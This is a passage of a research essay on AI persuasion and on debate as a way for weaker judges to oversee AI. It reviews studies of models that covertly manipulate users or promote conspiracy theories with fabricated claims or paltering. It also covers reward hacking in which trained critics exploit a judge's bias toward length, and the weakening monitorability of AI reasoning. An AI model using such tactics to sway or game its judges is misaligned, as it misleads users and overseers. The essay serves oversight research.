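Much larger experiments have compared different appeals directly. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, covered 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared their final opinions with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. They also randomly varied the models' instructions, such as to tell stories, appeal to the person's moral values, or supply facts and evidence.

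Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.3 points, while those told to use facts and evidence moved it by 10.6. The next best instruction beat the basic one by only 1.4 points. Appeals to moral values did worse than the basic instruction, and so did deep canvassing, which relies on listening and sharing personal experience. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point.

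Across the instructions, persuasion rose by about 0.3 points for each extra claim that a fact-checker could test. The number of such claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasion across all the study's conditions. The researchers did not assign the number of claims directly, so this part of the evidence is correlational.

They also checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims, using a language model whose ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate. But the instruction to use facts made some of the most persuasive models less accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the share of accurate claims was 62% with that instruction and 78% with others. The researchers then estimated what would happen with the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions:

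| | Average condition | Most persuasive conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Change in opinion | 9.4 points | 15.9 points |
| Checkable claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.1 |
| Share of claims that were inaccurate | 16.0% | 29.7% |

These figures imply about one false claim in an average conversation and between six and seven in the most persuasive ones. The number of accurate claims also rose, from about five to more than fifteen.

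The false claims may be a by-product of making so many claims. Telling one model to fabricate information did not make it more persuasive, though this was a weak test because the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. Across the whole study, the number of inaccurate claims had no detectable link with persuasion after the researchers controlled for the total number of claims.

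If training rewards persuasion, false claims matter even when they are only a by-product. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a reward model to predict which replies would change people's minds, then used it to choose the reply predicted to be most persuasive from at least twelve candidates at each turn. With open models, this raised persuasion by 2.3 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. The loss of accuracy was small, but nobody had asked the models to be less accurate, and the procedure only selected among replies they were already likely to give.

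A later paper, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. The AI systems moved opinion by 4.6 points more than champion debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and prepared in advance. The researchers then coached the debaters to compete against the AI and limited some AI systems to roughly a debater's message length and writing speed. Those systems made about 12 claims per conversation instead of 37, and their advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. The lower number of claims is the most likely reason, although shorter and slower messages also give people more time to think of objections.

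Participants in that experiment showed little ability to detect false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost unrelated to whether participants felt the persuader had lied or made things up (r = 0.05). Participants' feeling of having learned a lot was associated as strongly with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

These studies do not establish that people were reasoning from evidence. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that each claim may persuade a little, or that more claims make it more likely that one will suit the listener. Alternatively, people may take the number of claims as a sign of a strong case. If so, a long list of facts works partly as rhetoric, because it would sway someone who had not assessed any of them.

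Facts also seem to matter less when the aim is to get people to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested eight strategies for getting people to sign real petitions, with a control group that chatted about a neutral topic. Facts about the issue changed attitudes most but increased signing least, by 16.2 percentage points. A mixture of strategies that included emotional appeals increased it most, by 23.7 points. The effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. Rating an answer is probably more like reporting a belief than signing a petition. But an official who has to approve a payment or release a system must also act, and pressure may have more influence on that decision.

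### Models with instructions to manipulate

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine Google DeepMind studies with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants considered a public policy, an investment or a nutritional supplement. About a third read cards that favoured one side. The others talked to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had a covert goal of promoting one option. In half of these conversations, the researchers told it to use manipulative cues, including appeals to fear and guilt, false promises and false urgency. In the other half, they told it not to deceive.

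The researchers counted manipulative cues only in the policy conversations. Cues appeared in 30.3% of replies when the model had instructions to use them and in 8.8% when it did not. Both versions changed minds more often than the cards did, but they did not differ significantly from each other on any outcome. In the other subjects, the instructions made people more likely to strengthen an existing preference about investments and to switch to the other supplement. They made no significant difference to whether people switched investments or staked their bonus on the outcome.

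Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in belief, while maligning others and making people doubt their surroundings were associated with more. These are only correlations, and the researchers did not correct for the number they tested. A model might also appeal to guilt because someone is already resisting persuasion, which would make guilt look less effective than it is.

A smaller trial found a similar pattern when one option was clearly best. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, gave 233 people hypothetical financial or emotional problems, such as choosing a product or handling a conflict, each with one good option and three harmful ones. The trial compared a neutral assistant with two that had a hidden aim of promoting a harmful option, one of which also had a set of established psychological tactics.

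In the emotional problems, people moved to a harmful option in 12.8% of cases with the neutral assistant, 42.3% with the assistant that had only a hidden aim, and 41.5% with the one that also had the tactics. In the financial problems, the rate was about 60% with either manipulative assistant and far lower with the neutral one, for which the paper gives 35.8% in the abstract and 28.3% in the results. The tactics were associated with larger shifts in people's ratings of the options in the financial problems, but smaller shifts in the emotional problems.

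Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden aim can be enough to do harm. Their trial can't show that tactics have no effect, because the assistant that wasn't given a list of tactics could still use them. The list did make people more suspicious. In the financial problems, 28.9% of participants mentioned signs of an ulterior motive when the assistant had the list, compared with 13.2% when it had only the hidden aim. Advice that seems disinterested may therefore be harder for a judge to guard against than obvious pressure.

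Software that looks for manipulative language may not help much either. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) had 1,035 people in the US and UK ask GPT-4o everyday questions, such as whether to start investing. In some conversations the model had instructions to use manipulative tactics and a hidden incentive, either harmful or beneficial to the user, while in others it had neither. People's ratings of a related belief moved by an average of just under 16 points out of 100, in either direction.

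The researchers then scored every conversation with four existing methods for detecting manipulation or judging persuasion. Of the nine resulting scores, only a general rating of persuasiveness correlated significantly with how much beliefs changed, and that correlation was weak (0.14). The detectors may be bad at recognising tactics that do work. But a developer who used them to find verdicts distorted by manipulation would miss many cases and flag many harmless ones.

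### Conspiracy beliefs

Conspiracy beliefs are a hard test for factual argument because, on one influential view, people hold them to meet psychological needs and so resist contrary evidence. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had 2,190 believers discuss their theories with GPT-4 Turbo, which answered with evidence tailored to each person's reasons. Belief fell by about 20%, and the effect lasted at least two months.

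To find out why this worked, the follow-up study *Just the facts* compared eight versions of the conversation among 1,297 people. Belief still fell when the AI gave facts without otherwise trying to persuade, and when it told people it aimed to change their minds. The effect vanished only when the AI tried to persuade without any counterevidence. This is stronger evidence than a count of claims, because the researchers tested what happened when they removed the information. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, an experiment with 955 people, found that the conversations also work when people think the AI is human, so special trust in machines doesn't explain the result.

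All this would be reassuring if evidence worked only in favour of true conclusions. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested that in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each person named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a model argued either for it or against it. There was no group without a persuasive conversation, so the comparison is between the two directions. The first three experiments used GPT-4o:

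| Version of GPT-4o | False claims when arguing for the theory | Rise in belief | Fall in belief when arguing against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | 26.5% | 13.6 points | 12.1 points |
| Standard | 22.8% | 11.9 points | 12.9 points |
| Instructed to use only accurate arguments | 5.9% | 4.6 points | 11.0 points |

The first two versions raised belief in the conspiracy theories about as much as they lowered it, although 91% of the theories were false. People also rated the arguments for the theories as stronger and more informative than the arguments against them. They might have found the arguments against less welcome because they had chosen theories they already thought might be true.

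Telling the model to be accurate cut the rise in belief by about two thirds but made little difference to the fall in belief. Part of the improvement came from the model failing to argue for the theory in about 15% of conversations, and often arguing against it instead. When it did argue for the theory, it still had 64% of the standard model's effect, largely through paltering, which here meant stressing suggestive facts, leaving out context and placing true claims side by side so that they implied something false.

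The fourth experiment used newer models and allowed them to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief by 23.2 points, and 40.7% of its claims were false. Gemini 3 Pro raised belief by 16.1 points with 88.6% of its claims false, so more false claims evidently didn't mean more persuasion. GPT-5.2 usually refused to promote the theory or argued against it, and belief fell by 14 points.

Truth did have some advantages. In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard the case against their theory changed their belief by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. When a second conversation corrected the false claims, belief fell below its starting level. So people who had been misled could still respond to evidence if someone supplied it.

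### What a ban on emotional appeals would miss

A rule against emotional appeals would permit most of what worked in these experiments. A model could make 22 claims in a conversation, six or seven of them false, without trying to frighten or flatter anyone. It could also argue for a false conclusion using only true statements. Premise 3 is therefore too narrow. The danger comes from anything that persuades judges whether or not the conclusion is true, and the appearance of evidence can do that very well.

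A ban on non-rational persuasion might not apply to a model that makes 22 claims in nine minutes, since every claim would look like a reason. A rule that every claim must be accurate would do more good, judging by the two-thirds reduction that Costello and colleagues found, but it would miss paltering, where the model misleads through what it selects and omits. Requiring auditable arguments is stricter, provided that "auditable" means a judge can check the steps in the time available. In this case, the judge would have about 24 seconds for each claim.

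These results don't show that emotional appeals are harmless. The experiments used text, mostly in short conversations with a stranger, and a system that someone has confided in for months might have much more emotional influence. The instructions to manipulate did change some financial and health preferences. Emotion could also corrupt judgment indirectly, by making a judge feel that checking would be rude or unnecessary. The experiments measured beliefs and choices, so they provide little evidence about this indirect effect.

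### From voters and consumers to judges

Most participants in these studies had little reason to check what they read. The researchers paid them to take part, and political questions often had no correct answer, so a person whose opinion of a policy moved by ten points had not necessarily made a mistake. Judges in AI oversight, however, have a definite task, and developers can pay them for accuracy, give them time and train them.

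Some evidence suggests that knowledge and practice help people resist AI persuasion. In the contest with human persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI's advantage was 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. In the conspiracy experiments, frequent users of AI were harder to sway in either direction, while people who trusted AI were easier to sway. *Large language models are more persuasive than incentivized human persuaders* reports that people taking a quiz became less persuaded by an AI as the quiz went on, though their response to human persuaders stayed about the same. These gains are modest, and resistance is useful only if it is selective, because a judge who distrusts everything will also reject good answers.

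Accountability may also help. In their fourth experiment, Costello and colleagues asked people to write a social media post about the theory and say how likely they were to share it. Arguments against the theory changed what people would post far more than arguments for it did, even with models that changed private beliefs about equally in both directions. People may be more careful about claims they make in public. If so, judges who have to sign and defend their verdicts might make fewer errors than anonymous raters, but the experiment didn't test people judging an AI's work.

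Other findings suggest that attentive judges can still be misled. In *Just the facts*, people who scored higher on actively open-minded thinking, a readiness to consider evidence against one's own view, changed their minds more. Developers would want that quality in a judge because it leads to better verdicts when the evidence is sound, but it could also make a judge more responsive to fabricated evidence, which the study did not test. The consultants were professionals already trying to check the output. Wen and colleagues' evaluators were also careful, and the trained model still misled them more often.

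Judges also have a harder task than most participants in the persuasion studies did. The models in those studies mainly followed instructions, and few had been trained on what had persuaded people before, whereas a system trained on judges' verdicts can adapt to those judges over many thousands of answers. The subject may also be more difficult than a familiar political issue, with fewer facts that an outsider can look up.

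A judge can check a few claims and reject the whole answer if any of them is false, which participants in a conversation rarely do. Suppose the judge picks four claims at random and can settle each one conclusively. At the error rate in Hackenburg and colleagues' most persuasive conditions, the chance of finding at least one false claim is 1 − 0.703⁴, or about 76%. At the average error rate, it is about 50%. This rule makes it risky for the system to pad an answer with unreliable claims. The judge would have to check the claims using sources other than the system, as the consultant study's researchers also recommend, because the system's own replies can't establish whether the claims are true. The rule also wouldn't catch an answer made up entirely of true but misleading statements.

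## Whether an opposing debater protects the judge

Supporters of debate can reject premise 5, which holds that an opposing debater does not reliably remove the effect of a misleading appeal. Most people in the persuasion experiments talked to a single system that nobody contradicted. In a debate, the opponent gains by pointing out an invented statistic or a missing piece of context. Both debaters can also use the same rhetoric, so its effects may cancel out and leave the judge to decide on the evidence. If that happens, a developer could reward debaters only for persuading the judge and still get true answers.

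In the formula behind reward models, only the gap between two scores matters, so equally effective rhetoric on both sides would cancel out. Suppose defending the true answer is worth one point, because the evidence for it is better, and using rhetoric is worth two. If both debaters use rhetoric, the honest one still leads by one point and wins 73% of the time, the same as if neither had used any.

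Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which one AI argues for one answer unopposed. In most experiments, researchers make the consultant defend the wrong answer half the time. Because there is no rival, the judge compares the consultant's score with zero. If a consultant without rhetoric scores one point for defending the true answer and minus one for defending the false one, the judge accepts 73% of the true answers and 27% of the false ones, so 73% of verdicts are right. If rhetoric adds two points to each score, the judge accepts 95% of the true answers and 73% of the false ones, and only 61% of verdicts are right.

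Rhetoric does not cancel out if it helps one side more than the other. If the false answer makes a better story and gains an extra point from it, the debaters tie and the judge does no better than chance. Researchers can test the reply by measuring judges' accuracy as debaters and consultants become more persuasive. If the reply is right, accuracy should hold steady or rise in debate and fall in consultancy.

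### True facts and too few turns

Theory can show how much an opponent achieves when rhetoric plays no part. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, describe a simplified game called feature debate, in which a long list of separate facts, or features, describes the world completely. Two debaters see the whole list, and each gives a number as the answer to a question. They then take turns revealing one feature each, for N rounds. The debaters never lie, because an opponent could point out the lie and the judge can check any one feature. The judge starts with the correct odds for every feature, updates them correctly after each reveal, and then estimates the answer. The debater whose answer is closer to that estimate wins.

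Kovařík and Carey call a debate truth-promoting if the winning answer is exactly right in every possible state of the world whenever both debaters play as well as they can. A looser version allows an error of up to some fixed amount. Their main positive result is that a feature debate is truth-promoting if the answer depends on no more than N features, because either debater can reveal all of those features in N turns, whatever the opponent does, and the judge then knows the answer.

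The guarantee can fail completely if the debate is even one turn too short. When the answer depends on N + 1 features, the debate produces the largest possible error on some questions.

For example, suppose a quantity is the average of ten readings, each equally likely beforehand to be 0 or 1. Nine are 1 and one is 0, so the true value is 0.9. Each debater may reveal one reading. The debater who wants a high estimate reveals a 1, and the other reveals the only 0. The judge counts each of the eight unseen readings as 0.5 and estimates (1 + 0 + 8 × 0.5) / 10 = 0.5. Both debaters can foresee this, and they win by being close to the judge's estimate, so their best answer from the start is 0.5.

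Neither debater lied or appealed to emotion, and the judge made no arithmetic mistake. The judge in the model does ignore that the debaters chose which readings to show, but allowing for that would not help here, because they would show one 1 and one 0 whether the other eight readings were all 1s, all 0s or a mixture. More turns would help slowly, because the low side has only one useful reading and must fill its later turns with irrelevant facts. The estimate rises to 0.7 with five turns each and 0.9 with nine.

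Some questions are harder for one side than the other. Suppose a machine is safe only if all ten of its parts are sound. A debater who says it is safe must show the judge all ten, while the opponent only has to avoid mentioning them. A debater can also stall by revealing unlikely problems, each of which forces the opponent to spend a turn on the equally unlikely fact that solves it. The judge may run out of patience before the honest side has dealt with them all.

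Kovařík and Carey suggest that if reversing the order in which the debaters speak changes their payoffs a lot, the debate is probably far from the truth. This test can miss failures, though, as with the judge of the ten readings, who estimates 0.5 whichever side speaks first.

The theory is more encouraging when a few facts matter much more than the rest. In one version of the game, each turn reveals one binary digit of a feature, and each feature can affect the answer at most half as much as the one before it. If answers range from 0 to 1, the error is at most 1/8 after each debater has taken nine turns and at most 1/32 after 25, long before the judge has heard everything.

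Removing rhetoric is therefore not enough to ensure that a debate reaches the truth, because the debate also needs enough time for the facts that matter. The model can't be used to estimate how much harm rhetoric would add. Kovařík and Carey point out that real debaters might find the human equivalent of a software bug in the judge, or use bribes and threats, which work as long as the judge believes them.

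### Debates about stories the judge had not read

The main early experiments used questions about science fiction stories that the debaters could read and the judge could not. Software marked quotations that matched the text, so judges could be sure of those, but not of anything else the debaters told them, including what the quotations meant in context.

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) recruited mostly experienced student debaters to argue and judge, and also tried GPT-4 as the debater. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used only AI debaters, with both human and AI judges. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained a small model to win debates. The judge in each study chose between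 two answers, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Study | Debaters | Judges | Accuracy, consultancy | Accuracy, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | People | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | 54% | 76% |
| Arnesen and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | Fine-tuned GPT-4 Turbo | 68% | 77% |

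The one case in which an opponent did not help the judge was GPT-4, which was bad at defending wrong answers and so was already easy to catch. People judged it correctly more often when it was dishonest (87%) than when it was honest (74%). Skilled human consultants, by contrast, deceived the judge in 40% of the sessions in which they defended the wrong answer.

Khan and colleagues tested the prediction about persuasiveness. They made debaters more persuasive by generating several versions of each argument and keeping the one that another model, standing in for the judge, rated most convincing, without using the correct answers. As the debaters became more persuasive, the AI judge's verdicts became more accurate, whereas the same optimisation made verdicts less accurate in consultancy. Greater persuasiveness helped the debater with the true answer more than the one with the false answer. They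 observed this trend with AI judges, since the human judges in the main test saw only highly persuasive debaters.

The stronger debaters in this experiment used more and longer genuine quotations. To separate the effect of quotations from that of the surrounding argument, Khan and colleagues ran a smaller test with an AI judge that saw only quotations, only arguments, or both. The judge was most accurate with quotations alone and least accurate with arguments alone. Adding arguments to the quotations lowered accuracy in both debate and consultancy because it helped the side defending the wrong answer. The researchers kept the arguments in their other experiments because people find them more natural to read. They did not repeat this test on people, who may need an explanation to see why a quotation matters.

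That result supports the argument for auditable reasons more than the main result does. It also suggests that debate worked despite the prose. Khan and colleagues warn that, without verified quotations, a dishonest debater could invent a different story in which the wrong answer was right.

Quotations don't guarantee accuracy either. In the first experiment, human consultants quoted slightly more new text per round than human debaters, but their judges still made more mistakes. Michael and colleagues read the transcript behind every wrong verdict and tagged the causes. In 52% of the wrong verdicts in consultancy, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In 46% of the wrong verdicts in debate, the honest debater had failed to present important evidence when it was needed.

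They blamed rhetoric and style for 8% of the errors in each format, or about two cases each, which is too few to show whether an opponent weakens the effect of rhetoric on the judge. The counts may also be too low, since a reader of a transcript can spot a missing quotation more easily than the effect of a confident tone. This design does not separate the effect of a debater's eloquence from that of strong evidence, because the same people chose both the wording and the evidence.

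### What the opponent contributes

Arnesen and colleagues give the best evidence on training. They rewarded the debater according to the AI judge's confidence in its side, without using the correct answers. The judge was 4 percentage points more accurate after the debater's training. Training a consultant to persuade the same judge produced no clear change in the judge's accuracy.

After training, the debater quoted nearly twice as much text, while the consultant appeared to quote much less, though the drop was barely significant. In the trained consultant's second speech, 98% of the quotations repeated ones from its first. The researchers then showed the same kinds of arguments to a judge not used in training. Debaters that did well with the first judge also did well with the second (a correlation of 0.98), but the link was much weaker for consultants (0.51). The consultant seems to have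 learned partly what worked on one particular judge, which is the danger the argument describes.

However, most of the gain came from showing the judge arguments for both answers, rather than from exposing false claims. Arnesen and colleagues compared ordinary consultancy with two variants in which two consultants defended different answers without seeing each other's speeches. Accuracy was 68% with a single consultant. It rose to 72% when the judge rated the two consultants separately and the researchers combined the ratings, and to 75% when the judge read both consultants' speeches in one document. Full debate, in which each side could answer the other, reached 77%.

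So seven points of the nine-point gap between consultancy and debate came from hearing a case for each answer, without any rebuttal. The other two may not have come from rebuttal either, since the debaters and consultants had different training. One-round debates, which left no room for replies, produced equally accurate verdicts. The researchers found little evidence that refutation affected the judge's decisions.

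This changes the reply to premise 5. On this evidence, an opponent protects the judge mainly by presenting evidence the other side would have left out, and much less by exposing lies. The protection should be weakest where neither side has evidence that the judge can recognise as good. An opponent also does little for the judge when it cannot find the false step, as with obfuscated arguments.

### Judges who already have an opinion

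The judges of the science fiction stories had no prior opinion about the answers. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested people who did, 34 with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 with sceptical views. They judged whether factual claims about the disease were true, first alone and then after three rounds with either two GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o consultant. Each group made more than 200 judgments in each format.

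| Judges' prior views | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Debate improved accuracy by about seven points in both groups. The paper's abstract gives the benefits as 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptical ones, but those figures are the differences in final accuracy between debate and consultancy. The smaller difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.2). The larger one arose as much because consultants made judges less accurate as because debaters made them more accurate. When mainstream judges started with the right answer and the consultant argued against it, only 39.5% kept it.

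Mainstream judges moved from a right answer to a wrong one in 22.9% of consultancy sessions, compared with 8.6% of debates. This is good evidence that an opponent can protect people from being talked out of a correct belief. Even after a debate, nearly 30% of all verdicts were wrong, on questions where random guessing would be wrong half the time.

The debaters cited reference material, so judges had some facts to check, though they could not settle most of the science themselves. The design does not separate rhetorical skill from better evidence, but Rahman and colleagues used two AI models to classify the persuasion strategies. Both debaters and consultants relied mainly on evidence against the other answer, and rarely told stories, built rapport or encouraged empathy. The experiment therefore hardly tested whether debate can overcome emotional appeals, although it did test this for strong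 opinions.

In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tested whether it is harder for AI debaters to defend something they don't believe. They used 145 moral dilemmas and questions of opinion. They counted a model as believing an answer if it gave that answer most often across five attempts and kept to it when they reworded the question. Four models then debated one another before an AI judge.

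The models won more often when they defended what they believed. But a different AI model, which wasn't told the debaters' beliefs or the results, compared individual arguments and rated those that went against the debater's beliefs as clearer and more relevant. It also tended to rate them as better supported by evidence. If these ratings are right, the winning arguments were not the better-made ones.

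Carro and colleagues take the win rates to support the idea that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. The judge's own opinions could also explain them. The judge picked the same side of a given question in 78–86% of repeated trials, even as the debaters changed. If the judge and the debaters tend to share opinions, which is plausible for models with similar training, a debater who argues sincerely will often argue for the side the judge already favors. The questions also had no right answers, so the experiment could not measure accuracy, and the judge had no source text to check claims against. The experiment separates winning from one measure of argument quality, which few of the other studies do, but it can't show whether better evidence would have beaten better rhetoric.

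The models also tended to choose the position they expected the judge to favour. When the researchers described a judge whose outlook conflicted with a model's own view, models often switched sides, and two of the four switched more often when they had no opponent. An opponent therefore did not reliably stop the models from choosing a position to suit the judge.

### A critic for a judge who sees the whole task

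When the judge can't see the story being debated, debate looks useful partly because the debaters reveal some of the text. An AI judge checking code can usually see everything relevant but may still miss the mistake. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tested this case with programming problems and visual logic puzzles. One model proposed an answer, and a critic, free to agree or disagree, assessed it. A weaker model then decided whether the answer was correct. The comparison was also fairer than in earlier studies because the consultant defended its own answer instead of one the researchers had assigned.

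Debate helped in three of the five pairs of models tested. It added 7–16 points to a score that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers, mainly because judges accepted fewer wrong answers. In the other two pairs it made no measurable difference. Where debate helped, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge worked through the problem itself before accepting what the critic said.

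In the two unsuccessful pairs, adding a critic made judges less likely to check. One judge based 67–82% of its correct verdicts on its own checking without a critic, but 16–31% with one. It treated the critic's argument as testimony to summarise. This is a serious problem for using an opponent to make up for a judge's weakness, because the judge that would gain most from help may respond by checking less.

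Rebuttals added nothing measurable here either. A single critique gave the judge nearly all the benefit, and verdicts with and without the later speeches agreed in 94–99% of cases. Five pairs are too few to support a general rule. Because the weak critics always came with judges who stopped checking, the experiment also can't show which mattered more. Nor did the experiment vary rhetoric while holding the evidence fixed. But by reading how judges reached their verdicts, the researchers could distinguish those who tested a criticism from those who took it on trust.

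### Training against a weak judge

All this concerns the quality of individual verdicts, but the argument is mainly about what happens when a system trains on thousands of them and learns the judge's weaknesses. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, an AI judge supplies the reward. Reward hacking means scoring well by exploiting errors in the reward instead of doing the task. The researchers trained a model on competition-style mathematics problems, with a smaller model as the judge. They used answer keys to measure accuracy, but not in the training under the judge.

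In ordinary training, the judge read each solution and decided whether the final answer was right. The model's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell, and the judge became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. In debate training, the same model also played a critic, arguing that the solution was wrong and receiving whatever share of the reward the solver lost. The judge then remained about as good at telling right answers from wrong ones, and accuracy stayed near its peak.

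Peak accuracy with debate was only slightly higher, at 74.7% compared with 72.6%. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important than the extra two points, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and would probably train past the peak.

Debate training used a learning rate a quarter as large, and only half of each batch trained the solver. Slower training could explain some of the delay in exploiting the judge, but it less obviously explains the higher peak. In a further experiment with an even weaker judge, exploitation came sooner, and letting the solver answer the critic offset this. So rebuttals may help in training even though they did not affect single verdicts.

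The researchers had to limit the length of the critic's replies to get these results. In early runs without a word limit, the replies grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. Limits of 50 to 150 words stopped this but left the critic less room to explain real mistakes. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead to exploitation of the judge unless developers add some such restriction. They also describe concurrent work by Wells and colleagues in which the solver became more accurate but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

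The argument that the debaters' rhetoric cancels out assumed that both could use the same rhetoric. Here only the critic had a word limit, but the critic and the solver had different jobs, and the critic found a weakness in the judge that the solver could not offset. An opponent rewarded for persuading the judge offers some protection against the other debater, but it can also exploit the judge's weaknesses itself.

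The judge in this experiment could read the full solution and, in principle, check each step. The experiment tested debate against no debate, so it did not directly compare the effects of good evidence and good rhetoric. The runs without a word limit come closest to that comparison, because the critic's success in them depended far more on the length of its argument than on whether it was right. Length is a non-emotional feature of style, and it overwhelmed the judge even though an opposing debater was present.

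### Which version of the argument the results weaken

The results count most heavily against the claim that rewarding persuasion must lead away from the truth. Khan and colleagues selected arguments only for persuasiveness, and Arnesen and colleagues trained only on the judge's confidence, yet the judge became more accurate in both cases. Kenton and colleagues found that the reward was harder to exploit when a rival also tried to persuade the judge. Premise 4, that training rewards any appeal that wins favourable verdicts, is still correct. But an appeal that works when the judge hears only one side may fail once someone presents the other.

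The evidence supports the cautious wording of premise 5. An opponent often helps the judge, but not reliably enough for a developer to assume it will. It failed to help in two of five pairs of models, and in mathematics it helped only with a word limit. The benefits also depend on conditions a developer would have to check in each new setting, such as whether the critic is better than the judge and whether the judge tests the critic's claims.

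The evidence strengthens premise 6, that judges need auditable arguments, in one respect. Nearly every success involved something the judge could check, such as a marked quotation or a complete solution. Debate may work because it gives debaters a reason to produce such evidence, which would make it a way of getting auditable arguments rather than an alternative to them. The judge also needs enough of the relevant facts. In the ten-readings example, the judge could check every step of the debate and still reached the wrong verdict.

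These results weaken the oversight case for a strict ban on rhetoric, since judges became more accurate even though none of the debaters had to give it up. Free prose did lower accuracy in the test with quotations alone, which is a reason to limit it in some debates. But that test didn't distinguish rhetoric from ordinary explanation, and a ban that removed both could hurt human judges more than it helped them. The argument that the debaters' rhetoric cancels out also assumes that both are equally free to use it, so it wouldn't apply to a ban on only one of them.

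The experiments barely test emotional appeals. A better test would give human judges the same verified facts in every condition, then add an emotional appeal to the false side, with and without an opponent. If accuracy fell in consultancy but recovered in debate, the reply to premise 5 would hold for emotion as well as for evidence. If accuracy stayed low in both, developers would need to restrict the appeal itself. The test would also have to run long enough for debaters to learn which appeals work, since the critic in the mathematics experiment found the judge's bias toward length only through training.

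## What makes an argument checkable by a weaker judge

Debate mostly helped judges when it gave them something to check, so the definition of "checkable" matters. The definition of an auditable argument as one whose steps the judge can check is hard to test, because an argument can look checkable to someone who hasn't tried to check it. A testable version has to specify who the judge is, how much time the judge has, and how often the judge may be wrong.

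### Correct, legible, faithful and free of rhetoric

An argument can be correct, legible, faithful to how the system reached its answer, or free of rhetoric, and none of these properties guarantees any of the others. Suppose a system says that 1,001 is not prime because it equals 7 × 143. This is correct, and anyone with a calculator can check it. If the system adds that only a fool would disagree, the argument contains rhetoric but is just as correct and legible. If it claims to have tried 2, 3, 5 and 7 in turn when it actually remembered the answer from its training data, the argument is unfaithful, but the multiplication is still right.

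Suppose the system's argument is that 1,003 is prime because none of 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13 divides it. The answer is wrong, since 1,003 is 17 × 59. The argument is easy to follow, contains no rhetoric, and may describe exactly what the system did, but a judge who doesn't know how far to keep dividing could confirm all six divisions and approve the wrong answer.

A judge who only needs to know whether a claim is true doesn't need the model's explanation to be faithful, meaning that it describes how the model got its answer. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) notes that an explanation can be plausible without being faithful, and so asks whether a person can check its content instead. Faithfulness matters when the claim is about the system itself, such as whether it recommended a supplier because of the price. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder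 to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that help monitors oversee AI agents, partly by reading their written reasoning, are weakening, so visible reasoning is becoming a less complete guide to what models do. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add that some of these properties are weakening faster than they expected.

### Completeness and soundness

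Computer scientists have long studied interactive proofs, in which a weak verifier questions a powerful prover. The procedure should be complete, meaning that an honest prover can convince the verifier of true claims. It should also be sound, meaning that a prover can rarely convince the verifier of a false claim, whatever it does. A judge can achieve perfect completeness with no soundness by accepting everything, or perfect soundness with no completeness by rejecting everything. In the earlier example with assumed approval rates, rhetoric improved completeness but reduced soundness by much more.

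Zhang and colleagues apply these standards to a person who reviews a model's answer and sometimes makes mistakes. The person asks for details one at a time and checks each reply. They reject the claim if any check fails and accept it only after enough checks pass.

Let q be the highest chance that a false claim passes a check that the person carries out correctly, and let c be the lowest chance that the person carries the check out correctly. At worst, a botched check always passes a false claim. The chance that a false claim survives n checks is then at most

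[1 − c(1 − q)]ⁿ

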